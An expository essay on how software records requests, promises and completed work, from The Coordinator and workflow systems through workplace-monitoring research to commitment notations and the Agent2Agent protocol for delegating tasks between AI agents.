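London staff had worked overtime every week since the contract began. In six months they had cleared their in-trays during the working day only once, after PF2 had been down for three days. The overtime is weak evidence against PF2 because the system arrived with the contract, which may have brought other extra work. The breakdown is better evidence because the contract stayed in force, but it happened only once and we don't know how much work came in that week.

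Bowers and colleagues don't conclude that the company should have done without such a system. They think PF2 might even be a reasonable solution if bidders for such contracts counted the recording as a cost and customers were careful about what they demanded. This seems right, because the Department was buying a record of the printing as well as the printing, and somebody had to produce that record.

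### Putting the labels behind a form

The Coordinator's designers had meanwhile changed their approach. *The Action Workflow Approach to Workflow Management Technology* (Medina-Mora, Winograd and colleagues, 1992) describes a loop between a "customer" and a "performer", who may be colleagues. Its four phases (proposal, agreement, performance and satisfaction) cover much the same moves as The Coordinator's. But an organisation could now link many loops into a larger process, and use its own forms and its own names for the moves.

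Their main example is the review of a job candidate. The personnel director asks a personnel manager to run the review, and the manager chooses interviewers on an on-screen form. A smaller loop for scheduling the interviews runs inside the agreement phase, so the manager doesn't promise a date for the whole review until the interviews are scheduled. The system then opens a loop for each interviewer, who submits an evaluation form. If the form is a day late, the system sends a reminder. Once all the forms are in, the system marks the review complete and prompts the director to say whether she is satisfied.

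The interviewers don't have to pick "Report-completion" from a menu, because the process designer decided in advance that submitting the form counts as reporting completion. This removes much of the awkwardness, since most interviewers would expect to fill in an evaluation form anyway, and it may help explain why labelled workflows did well in hiring. But the underlying structure is just as firm, and the record now contains a declaration that no person made. If the manager thinks the candidate needs another interview, she may find that the system has already marked her work complete.

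Linked loops solved one problem that The Coordinator handled poorly. Ljungberg and Holm point out that a salesperson who accepts an order commits the whole firm, which then has to arrange smaller commitments between its departments. With linked loops, one loop can record what the firm owes the customer, and others can record what the departments owe each other. Ljungberg and Holm also think that people accepted such tools partly because the process was easy to change, which has nothing to do with speech acts. They object, however, that the approach assumes everything people do starts with somebody else's request. A printer might run off next month's covers without being asked, because the machine is free.

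Medina-Mora and colleagues, who worked for the company that sold the software, say their experience shows that the approach works, but they give no measurements.

Giorgio De Michelis, one of the commentators on the debate between Suchman and Winograd, tried a different way of loosening the structure. *Situating conversations within the language/action perspective* (De Michelis and Grasso, 1994) proposed the Milan Conversation Model, based on the complexity of communication at work and the way people's actions there depend on the situation. Bowers and colleagues describe the resulting system as letting people negotiate the work separately from communicating about it. Ruth and Paul could settle the date of the financial report in one place and chat about the branch figures in another. Paul would have less reason to wonder why Ruth had not marked a passing remark as a request, though he might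 still be unsure why she had made it in the chat.

*Rethinking CSCW systems* (Agostini, De Michelis and Grasso, 1997) later presented MILANO, a working prototype intended to be open, provide continuity, keep work in its context and integrate language with action. A prototype can show that such a system is feasible, but not that an office would keep using it.

### Taking steps out of order

Freeflow, a prototype from Rank Xerox's research laboratory in Cambridge, let people break the rules of a process and recorded that they had done so. Its designers thought that ordinary workflow software confused the record of what people have done with the rules for what they may do next. Such software typically gives each task three states (inactive, active and done) and opens the next task when the previous one is done, so the same states serve both purposes.

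Freeflow kept two sets of states for each task. The user states showed whether people had not begun the task, were working on it or had finished their part. The system states showed whether the task was waiting for something else to happen. A task was "disabled" if the missing step should come before it started, "enabled" if it wasn't waiting for anything, and "pending" if people could do the work but something else had to happen before it counted as finished. A rule that one task should follow another affected the system states, but people could still start early.

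The designers tried this out on their own laboratory's technical reports. Officially, a manager had to clear a paper for publication before anyone reviewed it. If the managers are away, the editor can start the review anyway. Freeflow displays a warning that this breaks a rule, and she confirms that she wants to go ahead. When the reviewers approve the paper, the review still appears as "Not Finished" because the clearance is missing. Once a manager clears the paper, the editor can mark the review as finished.

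This was an early trial by the people who had built the software, in a laboratory where nobody was auditing them. It demonstrates the mechanism, but we can't tell from it how a company under contract would use the freedom.

Kjeld Schmidt and Carla Simone wanted users to be able to change the rules of a "coordination mechanism" themselves, either for one case or permanently. They used the term for a procedure combined with an artefact, such as a form, that carries the procedure and shows how far the work has got. Their proposal built on Schmidt's view that people who work together also have to settle who will do what, when, how and with which materials, and that this is itself work.

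The difference between breaking a rule and changing it matters to anyone who reads the record later. In Freeflow, the editor breaks the clearance rule and the rule stays in place. If the editors could instead change the rule to allow review first, the next paper would produce no warning. A reader would then need to know which rule was in force at the time to tell whether anyone had broken it.

### A job with no order form

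The monthly report at the print shop shows how much the design affects the record. Suppose an operator prints the covers on Monday because her machine is free. The order arrives on Wednesday, and she prints the contents on Thursday. The table compares PF2 with a looser design modelled on Freeflow, which lets staff open a job before they have an order.

| Day | What happens | Entries in PF2 | Entries in the looser design |
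|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | The operator prints the covers | None, because the job has no number | Covers printed; order missing; the operator chose to go ahead |
| Wednesday | The order arrives, and the office registers the job | Job registered; the operator then adds the covers as a labour charge | Order received; covers now count as finished |
| Thursday | The operator prints the contents | Contents printed | Contents printed |

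By Thursday, PF2 shows the company registering the job and then doing the work, a tidy sequence like those in the finished files of Suchman's accounting office. The Department can check the charge for the covers, but it can't tell that the company printed them without an order.

With the looser design, the Department could see this and ask whether it happened too often. The company might not welcome that question, and staff who expected it would have a reason to wait until Wednesday to open the job. The two records would then be nearly the same.

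The records differ more if the customer cancels the report. PF2 would have no record of the covers, and the company would eventually find that it had less paper in stock than it thought. The looser design would show an open job with printed covers, the operator's name and no order. The company could then work out what its guesses cost, but it could also blame the operator for a practice that usually saved everybody time.

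A third possibility is a machine that will not start without a job number. The recorded sequence would normally be accurate, unless staff made up numbers or used another machine, but urgent jobs would have to wait for their paperwork. PF2 restricted what operators could enter but did not control the presses, so operators could work as they liked but could not record that work accurately.

### Letting the hearer object

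None of these designs focused on a recipient who disputes the request itself. In *Speech acts or communicative action?* (1991), Jan Dietz and Guy Widdershoven argued that this gap came from the theory. They thought The Coordinator's designers should have built on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's account of communication, which they considered superior to Searle's.

As Ljungberg and Holm summarise it, Habermas thinks that a speaker who is trying to reach an understanding claims at once that what she says is true, that it is right for her to say it, and that she is sincere. The hearer can challenge any of these three claims, and the two people then negotiate. Murray's study of workplace requests had produced a similar list. Habermas contrasts action aimed at understanding with "strategic" action, in which people pursue private goals.

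When Ruth asks for the report by Thursday, Paul might answer that the meeting isn't until Friday. He could also say that only his manager can give him such work, or that Ruth doesn't need the report and wants him to look slow. The Coordinator had no separate moves for these objections. Such moves would be useful because each objection calls for a different response. Ruth can check the date of the meeting, but she may have to involve Paul's manager to settle who can give him work.

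Ljungberg and Holm doubted that this would make better software. They argued that a theory can describe communication more accurately without being a better basis for design. They asked whether offices should encourage people to question each other's positions, and whether someone about to cheat a colleague would do it more effectively by announcing "I hereby cheat you". They preferred to use Habermas's ideas to consider whether an office should formalise its communication at all. Sharrock and Button, in *On the Relevance of Habermas' Theory of Communicative Action for CSCW*, added that Habermas enthusiasts often forget that people can dispute his theory too.

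The joke about cheating is a good argument against asking people to label their own strategic messages, but a weaker one against giving the recipient a way to object. If Paul could mark a request as disputed, a manager reading the record a year later would know that he hadn't just ignored it. But employees who are afraid to decline requests would be unlikely to use the option.

Dietz later developed DEMO, a method for modelling organisations. Dumay explains in *Demo or Practice* that DEMO separates what people have established between them from the state of the physical world. His example is an umpire who calls a tennis ball out when it was in. The call stands in the match, much as a requester's "complete" stood in The Coordinator. In DEMO, a conversation succeeds if neither person questions the other's claims. The hearer has a right to object, but his silence counts as agreement. That seems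 reasonable for two people of equal standing, but less so for Paul and a manager he fears.

Dumay reports that people had used DEMO successfully in several organisations, but that neither it nor the language/action perspective had entered the mainstream of information systems development.

### Tickets and issue trackers

Jones, writing in *Interactions* magazine, thinks that criticism of The Coordinator's model of conversation cut short the influence of the language/action perspective. Yet The Coordinator has much in common with help-desk ticket systems and with the issue trackers that programmers use to list faults and planned changes. A ticket usually names the person who raised it and the person responsible for it. It has a status, often a due date, and it stays on a list of open work until somebody closes it. Below these fields, people discuss the problem in ordinary sentences, without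 having to label each comment as a request or a promise.

These systems share the useful part of The Coordinator and lack its compulsory labels, but that similarity alone doesn't show that their designers took anything from it. Ljungberg and Holm observe that many traditional databases of orders, confirmations, deliveries, invoices and payments already had a structure much like the conversation for action. The print shop's paper dockets also kept an order together with its deadline as the job moved from one worker to the next. Anybody who has to keep track of work for other people needs to know who wants it, who has it and whether it is done, so designers could have arrived at the same fields from an order book.

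Besides the labels, the ticket leaves out whether its owner agreed to the work. Suppose Ruth opens a ticket for the financial report and enters Paul as its owner, which many trackers let her do without asking him. On Thursday the ticket shows Paul as responsible for overdue work that he may never have agreed to do, or even seen. In The Coordinator, the same request would have stayed on the lists as unanswered. A team can restore the distinction by adding a status such as "accepted", but its members then have to remember to use it.

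Closing a ticket can also mean less than reporting completion did in The Coordinator, where the requester had to agree. Many trackers let Paul close the ticket himself. Ruth can usually reopen it, but if she doesn't, a later reader can't tell whether she was satisfied, gave up or never noticed that he had closed it.

On the other hand, the comments can preserve what Paul said. If he writes "I'll try to get to this before Thursday," the ticket keeps the "try", whereas The Coordinator would have made him choose between a promise and some other move. Ruth and Paul may still argue on Friday about whether he made a promise, but they will have his words in front of them.

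### What a flexible record can prove

Making a record more flexible makes it weaker evidence of what happened. If staff can add work afterwards, the order of the entries no longer shows the order in which they did it. If anybody can close a ticket, its closure doesn't show that the requester got what she wanted. A strict record can prevent both problems, but only if people can't get round its rules. The printers could get round PF2's, so its entries were poor evidence of who had worked on a job and when, however precise they looked.

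How much proof an organisation loses when people work around a system depends partly on whether the record shows the workaround. With Freeflow, nobody could assume that a manager had cleared a paper before the review began, but anyone could see that the editor had knowingly started early. By contrast, a reader of PF2 could not tell which of London's labour charges were for work begun before the job had a number. At the northern shops, an auditor who doubted a bill would have done well to ask for the dockets, which were probably better evidence than PF2 because the operators wrote on them as they worked.

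Leaving a trace also takes effort. If operators start work too early several times a day, they will soon click through the warnings without reading them, and the auditors will face a long list of unexplained exceptions. So it makes sense to be strict only about facts that somebody needs to prove. The Department needed to know how many copies it was paying for, how long they had taken and what materials had gone into them. It had much less need to know which of three people had refilled the paper tray, yet PF2 required a single named operator for every process. If PF2 had allowed the three to be recorded as a team, the Department could still have checked its bill, and the printers would not have had to choose which of them would appear idle in the record.

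## What being recorded does to people and to the record

Suchman based her objection on what The Coordinator's designers had written, and nobody seems to have measured whether the program made office workers feel controlled. Psychologists have since measured how people respond to electronic performance monitoring, the use of technology to observe, record and analyse how employees do their jobs. Examples include cameras, location trackers and software that times call-centre conversations. These don't much resemble a list of promises, so the findings are only indirect evidence about The Coordinator. The findings are more relevant when an employer uses such a list to assess people.

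### Stress, satisfaction and performance

Siegel, König and Lazar (2022), in *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees’ job satisfaction, stress, performance*, combined results from 70 separate samples. They expected monitored employees to perform better, which is one of the main reasons employers give for monitoring, but they found practically no relationship between monitoring and performance. The table gives their main results as correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship.

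| Outcome | Samples | Correlation with monitoring | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job satisfaction | 16 | −0.10 | −0.16 to −0.04 |
| Stress | 34 | 0.11 | 0.05 to 0.17 |
| Performance | 32 | −0.01 | −0.06 to 0.03 |
| Counterproductive behaviour, such as wasting time online | 11 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.16 |

These effects are small. If an employer monitored half of a large workforce, a correlation of 0.11 would put roughly 55 of every 100 monitored workers in the more stressed half, compared with 45 of every 100 unmonitored workers.

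Some kinds of monitoring looked worse than average. Monitoring had a correlation of 0.27 with stress when the system gave people feedback, and about zero when it didn't. Job satisfaction was also lower when people got feedback. These findings count against the idea that showing people their own results makes monitoring kinder. The Coordinator gave similar feedback when it listed Paul's overdue promises for him. Satisfaction was also lower where people had performance targets, though the estimates were too imprecise to be sure of the difference.

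The link with stress appeared in real workplaces (0.16) but not in laboratories (0.00). In one laboratory study, students put wooden pegs in a box for five minutes, so they had little to fear from a bad score. Most of the workplace studies only compared people who were already monitored with people who weren't, which is a weakness because employers may monitor jobs that are stressful anyway, or start monitoring because staff are misbehaving.

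*A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2020), an early version of a study later published in *Personnel Psychology*, covered 73 samples with 17,512 people. It also found more stress among monitored people (a correlation of 0.19). In this version, monitored people did slightly better at their main tasks, but the result for overall performance was too close to zero to count as a gain. *Scientific American* later reported that Ravid's meta-analysis found no correlation between monitoring and performance. The two teams presumably drew on many of the same studies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had used separate ones.

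Ravid and colleagues also looked at why employers monitored people. Attitudes were worse when the purpose was to appraise staff or prevent losses. They seemed better when it was to help staff develop, but only three samples covered this and the result could easily be due to chance. Attitudes also tended to be better when employers monitored openly and less invasively. None of these approaches clearly reduced stress, although no study had measured stress under monitoring for development, the kind employees might find most useful.

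Some individual studies do find that monitoring is associated with better work. Zhang, Sun and Jin surveyed 223 employees in China twice for *Effect of Electronic Performance Monitoring on Employees' Job Performance* (2025). Monitoring was associated with better performance whether it was meant to develop staff or to prevent problems, partly because employees felt more capable. Bhave's *The Invisible Eye?* (2014) reports that call-centre staff scored higher on call quality when they were assessed more often, but these were the scores their employer used to assess them, and callers may or may not have got better help. An average near zero could mean that monitoring helps in some workplaces and does harm in others.

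### Monitoring by algorithms and AI

The largest recent study, *The association between core functions of algorithmic management and work-related health problems* (Müller, Danailova and colleagues, 2026), analysed telephone interviews with 27,242 workers in the EU, Norway and Iceland. More than a quarter said their organisation used digital devices to monitor their work and behaviour. These workers had 9 to 14 per cent higher odds of reporting each of five health problems, including fatigue, stress and accidents. For fatigue, that means roughly 41 people in 100 rather than 38. Software that allocated tasks, and devices that let third parties rate people's work, were associated with only two of the five problems.

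The interviews took place at one time, in spring 2022, so they can't show whether the monitoring came first. The researchers also adjusted for time pressure and lack of autonomy, which would hide part of monitoring's effect if monitoring causes some of that pressure. The question about monitoring was broad enough to include a manager looking through computer logs, so the result isn't specifically about AI.

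Nikolova's *Let Me Check on You* (2026) tested AI monitoring more directly. She asked 2,172 Dutch adults to judge job descriptions that were identical except for how the employer checked health and safety. People expected less satisfaction and less meaning from a job monitored by AI, alone or together with humans, than from one monitored only by human supervisors. The jobs were hypothetical, and people may get used to a system they dislike when they read about it. The study also didn't compare AI monitoring with no monitoring.

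The measurements support a moderate version of the surveillance objection. Tracking is associated with somewhat more stress, and employers can't assume that better work will make up for it.

### When people work for the measure

Ravid told Scientific American that people find ways around monitoring, such as tapping the keyboard now and then while reading a book at lunch. The record then shows them working. The employees in Grudin's example went further and wrote a program to change the dates on their files.

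In 2016 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau fined Wells Fargo $100 million because employees had secretly opened accounts in customers' names to meet sales targets and earn bonuses. By the bank's own analysis, they had opened more than two million deposit and credit card accounts that customers may not have authorised. Some employees invented e-mail addresses to sign customers up for online banking. The accounts existed, so anyone who checked the sales totals against the bank's systems would have found that they matched, and would have had to ask the customers to discover the problem.

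Targets don't always have this effect. Siegel and colleagues cite an experiment by Gosnell and others in which airline captains cut their fuel use, especially when they had a limit to meet. A captain can't easily lower the fuel figure without burning less fuel, but a bank employee could raise the number of accounts without finding a willing customer.

The Coordinator was better protected against gaming than the bank was, because the requester had to accept that the work was done. But if a manager had rewarded staff for the number of promises they kept, two friends could have raised their counts by sending each other easy requests.

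### The support department's log

Orlikowski (1995), in *Evolving with Notes*, describes a detailed record that most staff accepted in the customer support department of a software company she calls Zeta. About 50 specialists there answered technical questions by telephone. In 1992 the department built a call-tracking system in Lotus Notes, the program that had run into trouble at the consultancy she studied earlier. Two years later she interviewed 37 people at Zeta and sat beside specialists as they worked.

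Under the previous system, specialists kept notes on paper and often entered a call only once they had dealt with it. One manager estimated that about half the calls never got into the database. The new system required specialists to log every step as they worked.

In one record, Gillian Smith notes on a Friday that a colleague, Arthur, will refresh his memory about a customer's problem and get back to her. On Monday Martha Robinson asks Tom Brown to take the call over, and to let her know if he can't. Brown writes that he isn't sure the thing is possible and will ask Jenny Jones. On Tuesday Jones gives the answer and adds that she couldn't reach the customer. The staff recorded a promise, a request and a chance to refuse in ordinary sentences, without having to label any remark as a request. Fields on the form show who has the call, how serious it is and whether it is still open.

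The specialists used this log constantly. It grew from about 4,000 records to 35,000 in two years, and they estimated that they could resolve between 35 and 75 per cent of calls just by searching it. They also used it to check what they had already tried and to pick up a colleague's call without starting again. One specialist found an old record that exactly matched the error she was looking for, but its explanation was useless. Annoyed, she checked who had written it and found that she had. Her colleagues retold the story as a lesson in keeping good notes.

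The log also protected staff from customers who wrongly complained that nobody had called them back. Specialists browsed each other's open calls and added suggestions without being asked. New recruits practised on old calls and started answering the phone after five or six weeks instead of the usual eight.

Managers said the department could not have coped without the system. The department was taking about 1,200 calls a month, roughly twice as many as a year earlier, and its staff had not doubled. But it kept no formal measures of productivity, so the managers' account is the only basis for judging how much the system helped.

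Managers used the log to see who had too many open calls and give them time off the phones. They used the totals to argue for hiring more people. They also used the log to assess staff, but mainly by reading the entries to see how a specialist had approached a problem, whether a colleague could follow the notes, and how much help the specialist had given others. They watched people in meetings and on calls as well.

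Some specialists still worried that managers would start counting their calls, or judge them by how fast they got rid of each one. One said that on busy days the first reaction to a manager's comment on a call was resentment. Others were glad that their work was visible, and one called the log "my brag record". Orlikowski didn't measure stress, so staff may have accepted the log and still found it a strain.

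### What staff changed in their notes

Once colleagues could read their notes, specialists wrote more carefully. One spent longer on each comment to make sure it was accurate and unambiguous, which had not mattered when the notes were private. Specialists also left out sarcastic remarks about customers and colleagues, partly because the person mentioned might read the entry months later.

So the log came to contain better explanations of technical problems but less about what staff thought of each other. Some of what they left out was only rudeness, but some might have been useful. One American specialist, exasperated that an overseas office passed on calls without first searching for the answer, complained to a manager in person. Anyone who relied on the polite entries could have missed a real problem between the two offices. But staff still felt able to write that they weren't sure of something,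 as Brown did, and that matters more in a support log than frank opinions of colleagues.

The log could also mislead the people who used it most. Under pressure to answer quickly, some junior specialists gave customers several old solutions to try and hoped one would work. This produced a fast reply but didn't establish what was wrong. More experienced staff looked for entries in which the customer had confirmed the solution worked, and they learned whose notes to trust.

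The managers limited who else could read the log because it showed work in progress, including first answers that turned out to be wrong, and they did not want other departments attacking their staff over it. They gave access to people they trusted and planned to withdraw it if those people were replaced. When a regional office wanted to know what its clients were calling about, a manager spent about 20 minutes a week preparing extracts. The user guide included a warning in red that anyone whose use of the log harmed the department would lose access.

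Other departments at Zeta had a harder time with Notes. Their databases of software faults were linked to the support log, and a manager in one department complained of finger-pointing. People had started asking whether the testers or the developers were working fast enough, instead of which faults they still had to fix before the product could ship. The developers also had less political reasons for resisting the system. They had deadlines, didn't think recording faults was their real work, and had liked their old database better.

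### What separates accepted records from resented ones

The contrast within Zeta is useful because the company and the software were the same for both groups. The support staff needed the log to do their own jobs, but for the developers it was mostly extra work that helped somebody else. This fits Grudin's argument about who does the work and who benefits. The best-supported condition for acceptance is that the people who do the work of recording also benefit from it.

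What managers do with a record also matters. At Zeta, managers read the entries and used them to redistribute work, and the specialists' main fear was that managers would start counting them instead. Orlikowski thought that the department's cooperative culture helped a great deal, and that the same monitoring would probably have seriously worried people in a more competitive and controlling workplace. The limits on access probably helped too, because staff could admit a mistake without worrying that the sales department would use it against them. But these conclusions come from one department, and the managers who protected its staff could have changed their minds. Telling people what their employer records and why seems to improve their attitudes, but there is little evidence that it makes monitoring less stressful.

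EU law deals mainly with that last condition and with people's right to challenge decisions. The Platform Work Directive gives workers the right to be told about automated systems, to have a human review significant decisions, and to contest decisions that affect their working conditions, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026). The directive covers people who find work through digital platforms, such as delivery riders, but not ordinary office staff. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law, and Stawiska (2026) reported in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* that all but four missed the deadline. The day before, Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) had reported in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* that Italy, Slovakia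 and Estonia had adopted the necessary laws.

The EU's AI Act reaches further into ordinary workplaces, requiring employers to tell workers and their representatives before they use a high-risk AI system at work, a category that includes systems for monitoring and evaluating staff. The Act's rules on high-risk systems were due to start applying in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them. Neither law requires employers to make a record useful in the daily work of the people who keep it, which is the condition that seems to have mattered most at Zeta.

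## How software agents record tasks and commitments to one another

In the late 1980s computer scientists began designing a common language for programs that send each other requests. They called these programs agents, and during the 1990s they hoped that agents from different companies would trade and schedule work among themselves. Ordinary software runs whatever function other software calls, but an agent had to be able to refuse. Agents therefore needed ways to request, agree and decline, and their designers took these from the theory of speech acts, as The Coordinator's designers had.

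One early language, KQML, came out of a US defence research programme. Each message gave its sender, its receiver, its content and the act it performed, such as "tell". But projects developed their own dialects, so agents from one project could not interpret messages from another. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), a standards body, tried to prevent this by giving each act a formal definition.

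### Messages defined by what the sender believes

FIPA's *Communicative Act Library Specification* (2002) includes acts for requesting, agreeing, refusing, proposing terms and rejecting a proposal. An agent that refuses a request also explains why, according to the lecture notes *ACL & Protocols*.

FIPA defined acts such as "inform" and "agree" by the sender's beliefs and intentions. An agent may "inform" another that it is raining only if it believes this and doesn't think the other already has a view about it. To "agree" is to inform the other agent that one intends to do what it asked. So if Paul's agent agrees to send a report, its message officially means that it intends to send the report.

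Munindar Singh, a computer scientist at North Carolina State University, objected to this approach in 1998, while FIPA was still drafting the standard. He thought a standard was useless unless people could test whether an agent complied with it. In a dispute over a purchase between two companies' agents, FIPA's definitions would require someone to find out what each agent believed in order to decide which one broke the rules. Most programs contain no list of beliefs to inspect, and even two programs with identical lists may behave differently because the rest of their code differs. In practice, an agent complied if its designer said it did, and Singh pointed out that the designer could say so by adding the comment "This program is correct".

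The definitions also ruled out some ordinary remarks. Suppose two agents have haggled over a price, and one closes the deal with "Okay, so the price is $5." Under the rules of Arcol, the France Télécom language on which FIPA based its draft, the agent could not send this message because it knows that the other agent already believes it. Arcol also required agents to be sincere, which made it a poor language for negotiation. Singh contrasted this with an auction, where a bidder owes the price whether or not he meant to pay.

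Many of today's agents write out their reasoning. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, cautions that what a model writes does not always match its internal state. An auditor who reads that Paul's agent "intends" to send the report therefore can't be sure that the agent has that intention.

### Commitments that outsiders can check

Singh proposed defining messages by the commitments they create between the parties. In later papers he and other researchers wrote a commitment as C(debtor, creditor, condition, outcome), which means that the debtor owes the creditor the outcome if the condition comes about. Anyone who can see the messages and the relevant events can work out which commitments exist, without knowing what either agent believes. There are six operations on a commitment:

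- Create: the debtor takes it on.
- Discharge: the outcome comes about, so the debtor owes nothing more.
- Cancel: the debtor withdraws.
- Release: the creditor lets the debtor off.
- Delegate: the debtor passes the commitment to a new debtor.
- Assign: the creditor passes the benefit to a new creditor.

Suppose Ruth and Paul now each have an agent, R and P, and the branch offices have one called B. R asks P for the financial report.

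| Day | What happens | Commitment afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | R asks P for the report by Thursday | None |
| Monday | P agrees, provided that R opens the sales accounts to it by Tuesday | C(P, R, accounts open by Tuesday, report by Thursday) |
| Tuesday | R opens the accounts | C(P, R, true, report by Thursday) |
| Wednesday | P delegates the job to B, which accepts | C(B, R, true, report by Thursday) |
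| Thursday | The day ends without a report | B has violated the commitment |

The request creates no commitment, because P can still refuse. "True" in the third row means the condition has been met and P now owes the report unconditionally. If R had kept the accounts closed until Wednesday, the condition would have failed and P would have owed nothing.

Nobody has to report the violation on Thursday, because it follows from the facts. The Coordinator, by contrast, had no state for an overdue promise. Singh's notation also has no fixed sequence of steps. He specified the rules for an exchange as a set of commitments instead of a finite state machine so that agents could handle exceptions. For example, if B sends the report straight to R without telling P, B has still discharged the commitment.

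Wednesday's delegation is more troubling because P has passed its commitment to B, and R may know nothing about B. People normally can't transfer a debt to someone else without the creditor's consent. The agents' rules could require R's consent, or keep P's commitment in force alongside B's, so that both are in breach on Thursday. The notation can express either rule, but somebody has to choose one before the report is late.

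Cancellation needs a similar rule, since a commitment means little if the debtor can cancel it freely. Singh proposed another commitment to govern what the agents may do with the first. For example, if P cancels after Tuesday, it might have to send R partial figures by Thursday noon.

Singh's approach makes a commitment public, but its conditions of fulfilment can still be as vague as they were in The Coordinator. The agents could write the outcome as "R accepts the report by Thursday", but R could then put P in breach by rejecting good work.

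### What Agent2Agent records

The Agent2Agent protocol, or A2A, is a standard that lets one company's AI agent give work to another's. Google published it in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation that June. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations* reports that companies were using it in production within a year. Version 1.0 came out in March 2026 and version 1.0.1 in May. In August the protocol moved to the Agentic AI Foundation. Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) described the move as a step towards mixing agents from different suppliers.

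One agent, the client, sends a message to another, the server. The message has an identifier, a marker for which side sent it, and content in the form of text, files or structured data. It has no field for the kind of act it performs, such as a request or a promise. *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), from the open-source agent identity project AGNTCY, points out that it has no field for the requested operation either, so the server has to work out from the content what the client wants.

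This nearly reverses The Coordinator's design, because the receiving agent interprets the text, and the labels describe only what happens to the work afterwards.

Those labels exist only if the server opens a "task". The guide *Life of a Task* explains that the server can instead answer a simple request with an ordinary message, in which case neither side has a task to track. A task is always in one of nine states, which Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* defines. "Submitted" means that the server has acknowledged the task, and "working" means that it is processing it. In two other states, the task is paused because the server needs more input or authorisation. Four states are final: completed, failed, cancelled and rejected. The ninth, "unspecified", means that the task's state is unknown.

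The table compares these states with the moves in The Coordinator.

| Move or fact | The Coordinator, version 1.5 | A2A, version 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The sender chooses "Request" and types the text | An unlabelled message, which may lead to a task |
| Acknowledgement | A standard note that changes nothing | Submitted |
| Promise | The recipient chooses "Promise" | None; "working" means only that the agent is processing the task |
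| Counter-offer | A separate move, with a new date | None; the agent can pause for input and suggest terms in text |
| Refusal | Decline | Rejected |
| Backing out after agreeing | Cancel, with or without a new promise | Rejected, or failed if there was an error |
| Withdrawing the request | Cancel | The client asks the server to cancel, which may not succeed |
| Progress report | Interim report | Status updates and partial results |
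| Asking for permission midway | A free-form comment | Authorisation required |
| Reporting completion | The promiser reports; the requester accepts or declines | Completed, which is final |
| Deadlines | Up to four dates for each conversation | No field |
| Who is answerable | Two named people | The agent's provider, if its entry gives one; no person |

The missing promise matters more for a two-day job than for a five-second one, because the client may need to know early on whether to look elsewhere. With a five-second job, the result arrives almost as soon as a promise could.

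"Rejected" also covers two situations that The Coordinator distinguished. A server can reject a task at the start, or later when it finds that it can't or won't finish. The task stores its current status but not earlier ones, so anyone who wants to tell the two cases apart has to read the messages or save the updates as they arrive.

### Ruth's report as an A2A task

Suppose Ruth's agent asks Paul's for the report by Thursday. The deadline appears only in the text of the message. Paul's agent opens a task and starts work, then finds on Wednesday that the Leeds branch's figures are late. It can pause the task and ask whether Friday would do, which is in effect a counter-offer. If Ruth's agent agrees, the new date is also recorded only as text. Tomašev and colleagues consider free text a brittle way to settle scope, cost and liability, and want structured negotiation before an agent accepts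 a task. But free text does allow a qualified answer such as "Friday, unless Leeds is late again", which The Coordinator's menu did not offer.

If Paul's agent sends no update and Thursday passes, the task still shows "working". A program that checked only the standard fields could not detect that the report was late. The two companies could agree to put a due date in the field for custom data, but another company's agent would not check for it there.

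On Friday Paul's agent sends a report without the last quarter and marks the task completed. Ruth's agent cannot decline it. According to the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, a task in a final state accepts no further messages, so Ruth's agent has to open a second task, which can refer to the first. The first task stays marked completed, so a manager who compared suppliers by their share of completed tasks would credit Paul's agent for the faulty report, and perhaps again for the correction.

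A careful designer could have Paul's agent ask "Is this what you wanted?" before it marks the task completed. The protocol allows this but does not require it.

In A2A, the server creates the task's identifier and stores the task's current status, the time of that status, the messages and the results. In The Coordinator, each person's computer had its own copy of the record. Ruth's agent can ask the A2A server for the record and save it, but the server may return fewer messages than the agent requests. In *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers, Ghumare (2026) warns that the standard software kits keep tasks in memory unless the developer connects a database, so a restart erases them.

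The record also leaves out how the other agent did the work. A2A treats that agent as opaque, meaning the client does not see its tools, memory or plans, as Ghumare explains in the first part of the guide. That suits companies with trade secrets. But if Paul's agent took the wrong figures from a database, the A2A record would contain the bad report but not the source of its figures. Paul's company might have separate logs of its database and other tools, and somebody would have to match them with the task.

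No field identifies a responsible person. Each agent publishes an "agent card" describing its skills and how to reach it, and the card can name the organisation that provides the agent. The provider can sign the card so that others can detect tampering, but Ghumare stresses that a signature does not settle whether the organisation can be trusted with work. The client's messages are marked "user", even when the client is an agent working for another agent. The login details may show which account made the request, but not which employee wanted the report.

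### Proving who gave an agent its authority

Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 would link an agent's actions to a person or company. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), Tobin South and colleagues build on the standards behind "sign in with" buttons on websites. Their scheme uses three digital tokens. One identifies the user and another identifies the agent. The third, a delegation token, links the two and sets out what the agent may do and for how long. A service can check all three before acting on the agent's request.

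*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) describes a similar design for systems with no central authority. The owner signs a credential that is valid for only one agent. In the paper's example, Alice lets her agent trade up to $50,000 between two set times. The permission expires at the second time, but she can revoke it earlier if the agent misbehaves. Unlike an A2A task, the credential identifies Alice as the accountable owner.

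*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2025) proposes binding an agent, or a particular action, to the legal identity of a person or company, so that others know whom to pursue. It also proposes channels for reporting incidents and ways of undoing an agent's actions. A later draft hosted by the IETF, the body behind many internet standards, proposes applying or extending the login and permission standards that companies already use instead of creating new protocols.

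All of this can show that Alice authorised her agent to trade, but not that she wanted a particular trade, because a permission is much broader than a request. AGNTCY distinguishes standing authority, which an agent has whatever it is working on, from authority tied to one task. Existing products can enforce standing authority by letting an administrator list the tools an agent may use and mark some as needing a person's approval.

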